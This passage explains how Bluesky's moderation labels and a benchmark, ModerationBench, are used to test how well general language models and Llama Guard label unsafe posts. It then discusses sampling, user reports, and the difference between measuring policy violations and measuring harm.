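Outsiders can run a similar check on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its users' posts and its own moderation labels. Bluesky attaches labels such as "porn" or "rude" to posts, and its app hides the post, shows a warning or just displays the label, depending on the user's settings. Software applies most labels for sexual and graphic images, while human moderators apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", usually after a report.

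Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used this data in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* to build ModerationBench, a test set of 4,000 posts from 2025 in four equal parts. Two of the researchers labelled every post according to Bluesky's policy, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

| Posts | What they test | Judged unsafe by the researchers | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
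| Random posts | Finding rare violations among ordinary posts | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated posts | Recognising what Bluesky already labels | 83.7% | 100% |
| Unmoderated lookalikes | Finding violations that Bluesky missed | 34.6% | 0% |
| Posts from verified organisations | Leaving harmless posts alone | 0% | 0% |

Only the random posts can be used to estimate how much Bluesky misses overall. The researchers found the lookalikes by searching 40 million posts for the unlabelled ones most similar to each moderated post, so the 34.6% is a rate among suspicious posts. A kind of abuse that looks nothing like what Bluesky has already moderated would be missing from both the moderated posts and their lookalikes.

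*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample Bluesky had labelled. It had labelled six of the ten posts of kinds that software labels, but none of the 17 of kinds that depend on human moderators. That result is consistent with the low reporting rates on other platforms, although with so few posts, the true share of such violations that Bluesky labels could be as high as 20%. The labels also arrive late. The median delay after posting was 8.4 days for "rude" labels, compared with 5.5 seconds for "porn".

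### How the models scored

Majumdar and colleagues gave several general-purpose models Bluesky's policy and asked them to label the posts. The table shows the four models the researchers examined most closely. Anyone can download Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

| | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
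| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that the best model nearly triples Bluesky's F1 score on random posts, but the gap is probably smaller. The recall figures in the table fit a test on only 24 of the 27 unsafe posts, with three of the 24 labelled by Bluesky. The researchers may have left out posts with video. On all 27 posts, Bluesky's recall was 22% and its F1 score was about 0.36.

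The models found more violations than Bluesky did, but they also made more mistakes. Judging by its scores, Gemini found 16 unsafe posts and wrongly labelled about 13 harmless ones. A platform that hid every post Gemini labelled would hide almost as many harmless posts as unsafe ones. When Gemini is used to measure prevalence, its wrong labels and the violations it missed partly cancel out. It would count about 29 violations where the researchers found 24, an overestimate of about a fifth.

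All four models had an F1 score of 0.92 on the moderated posts, barely above the 0.91 that a model would get by labelling every post unsafe. The posts from verified organisations were also too easy to be a good test. With the full policy, none of the models flagged any of them, although the same models wrongly flagged harmless random posts. News agencies and universities rarely post the dark jokes and friendly insults that classifiers often misclassify.

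Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier built to screen conversations with chatbots, had an F1 score of 0.14 on random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised the score to 0.24, but Llama 4, a general model, scored 0.44. A classifier trained on one company's definition of harm may be hard to adapt to another's.

### Written rules or past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues also compared instructions with examples as ways of telling a model what to look for. The instructions were one-sentence definitions of the labels, and some versions added the reasons for the policy and detailed rules on what each label covers. In the other setup, the model received the short definitions and ten past posts for each label, most of which Bluesky had moderated. The comparison matters here because a platform's past decisions on hostile posts come largely from user reports.

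Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Typical examples of each label worked about as well for the strongest model, Gemini, which scored 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy. With examples, Gemma's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review did worse because the models labeled too many posts as rude.

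Including examples also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and made labelling with the Gemini and GPT models cost about three times as much. A platform with a clear written policy may therefore gain little from showing a model its old decisions. But the researchers didn't test the full policy and examples together, which might have worked better than either alone. Bluesky's policy is also short, at about 3,000 words, compared with about 26,000 for Meta's.

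### Building a test set without flags

The main fault of a test set made from confirmed flags is that it omits violations nobody reported. ModerationBench avoids this, but its random part is too small for precise results. Estimating recall to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 unsafe posts, and if 2.7% of posts are unsafe, finding that many means labelling about 14,000 random posts. Pinterest's method can reduce that number, provided the platform records each item's chance of selection. Flags can help in the same way. A platform could include every flagged post and a random one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each sampled unflagged post 1,000 times.

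ModerationBench gives every post equal weight, so an insult that nobody read counts as much as one that a million people read. Pinterest samples views instead, so it measures what people saw.

The people who label the test set need enough context to judge each post. Majumdar and colleagues read each post without the conversation around it. In their sample of moderated posts, 97% of those that Bluesky had labelled "rude" were replies, and Singh and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with only 51% of the "rude" labels. The moderators may have seen the rest of the conversation, so some of the posts that the researchers called safe may have been abusive. The two researchers also disagreed at first about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they finally called unsafe. A model's score against such labels partly measures agreement with the researchers' personal judgment.

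### What users can still tell a platform

A language model with a written policy can label posts that nobody flagged, but it can find only what the policy describes, and only in the content the platform samples. Users can report anything that has a report button. In its transparency report, Bluesky (2026) counted 9.97 million reports in 2025, from about 3% of its users. Of these, 119,344 were about lists, which users create to group accounts. Some people had begun to give lists abusive names, which a sample drawn only from posts would not include.

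Bluesky also keeps an "Other" option for harms that fit no category. About 22% of reports ended up there, though many were older reports that the company couldn't match to its new menu. Pinterest's sampling can also turn up new harms. When the same heavily viewed violations keep appearing in the samples, experts check whether they are a new threat, a gap in the policy or a mistake by the model. But sampling may never catch a scam that reaches a few hundred people, which a victim can report the same day.

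Sometimes only the target knows what a post means, as with the remark about contact lenses that a teenager reported to Facebook. Under Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy, some content breaks the rules only if the target reports it herself, such as comparing a private person to a lion or describing her body in neutral or positive terms. No model can label such a post correctly from its words alone, because the same words are allowed until she reports them.

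These cases are also missing from Meta's measurements. Meta explained in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) that its prevalence figure covers only bullying it can recognise without further information, such as a report from the target, and its enforcement report describes the same restriction. The figure was nearly stable when Meta began waiting for reports of bullying in 2025, but it left out much of the abuse for which the target's report matters most.

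Reports can also suggest that the policy itself is wrong. Bluesky studies reports that led to no action for signs that its rules are unclear or differ from what users expect. Of its 1.99 million harassment reports in 2025, 1.86 million fell into a general category that includes a lot of rude behaviour short of hate speech or targeted abuse. A model applying the policy would correctly label much of this behaviour as allowed. The complaints give Bluesky a reason to review its rules, but they don't prove that it should ban the behaviour, since people also report opinions they dislike.

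### Measuring violations instead of harm

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), another paper on Pinterest's system, describes the result as prevalence "as defined by the labeling rubric". This figure can drop when a platform loosens its rules, as Meta did in 2025, even if users see the same posts. Pinterest can detect such drops because its experts relabel the gold set when a policy changes, and it sometimes relabels older samples under the new rules.

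Relabelling makes the figures comparable over time, but they still leave out harm that no version of the policy covers. Dobi and colleagues nearly raise this problem when they discuss the model's false positives. Experts usually find these items borderline rather than innocent, so a figure inflated by them still reflects a worse experience for users. Pinterest nevertheless counts them as errors because the measure has to match the written policy. This keeps the measure consistent but discards information about harm.

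The omission could be large. Suppose 0.4% of views go to violating content and half of those upset the viewer, while 1% of all other views are upsetting. About 1.2% of all views are then upsetting, and only a sixth of those involve a violation. Halving the violating views would halve prevalence but reduce upsetting views by only about 8%.

Prevalence also counts some views that the viewer wanted, such as views of adult content they searched for, and it gives every view the same weight. A threat read only by its target adds one view, while a mildly gory video may add a million. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring how many users saw at least one violation each day, which would stop a few heavy viewers from dominating the figure. That measure would still give the target of the threat the same weight as someone who scrolled past the video.

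A platform could measure the gap between violations and harm by asking people about a random sample of posts they have just seen and having a model label the same posts under the policy. Instagram's survey asked about experiences over a week, so nobody could match most answers to a particular post. Linking each answer to a post would show which upsetting posts the policy allows and which violations don't upset the people who see them. The survey would still miss harm to people who skip the question and to grooming victims who trust their abuser.
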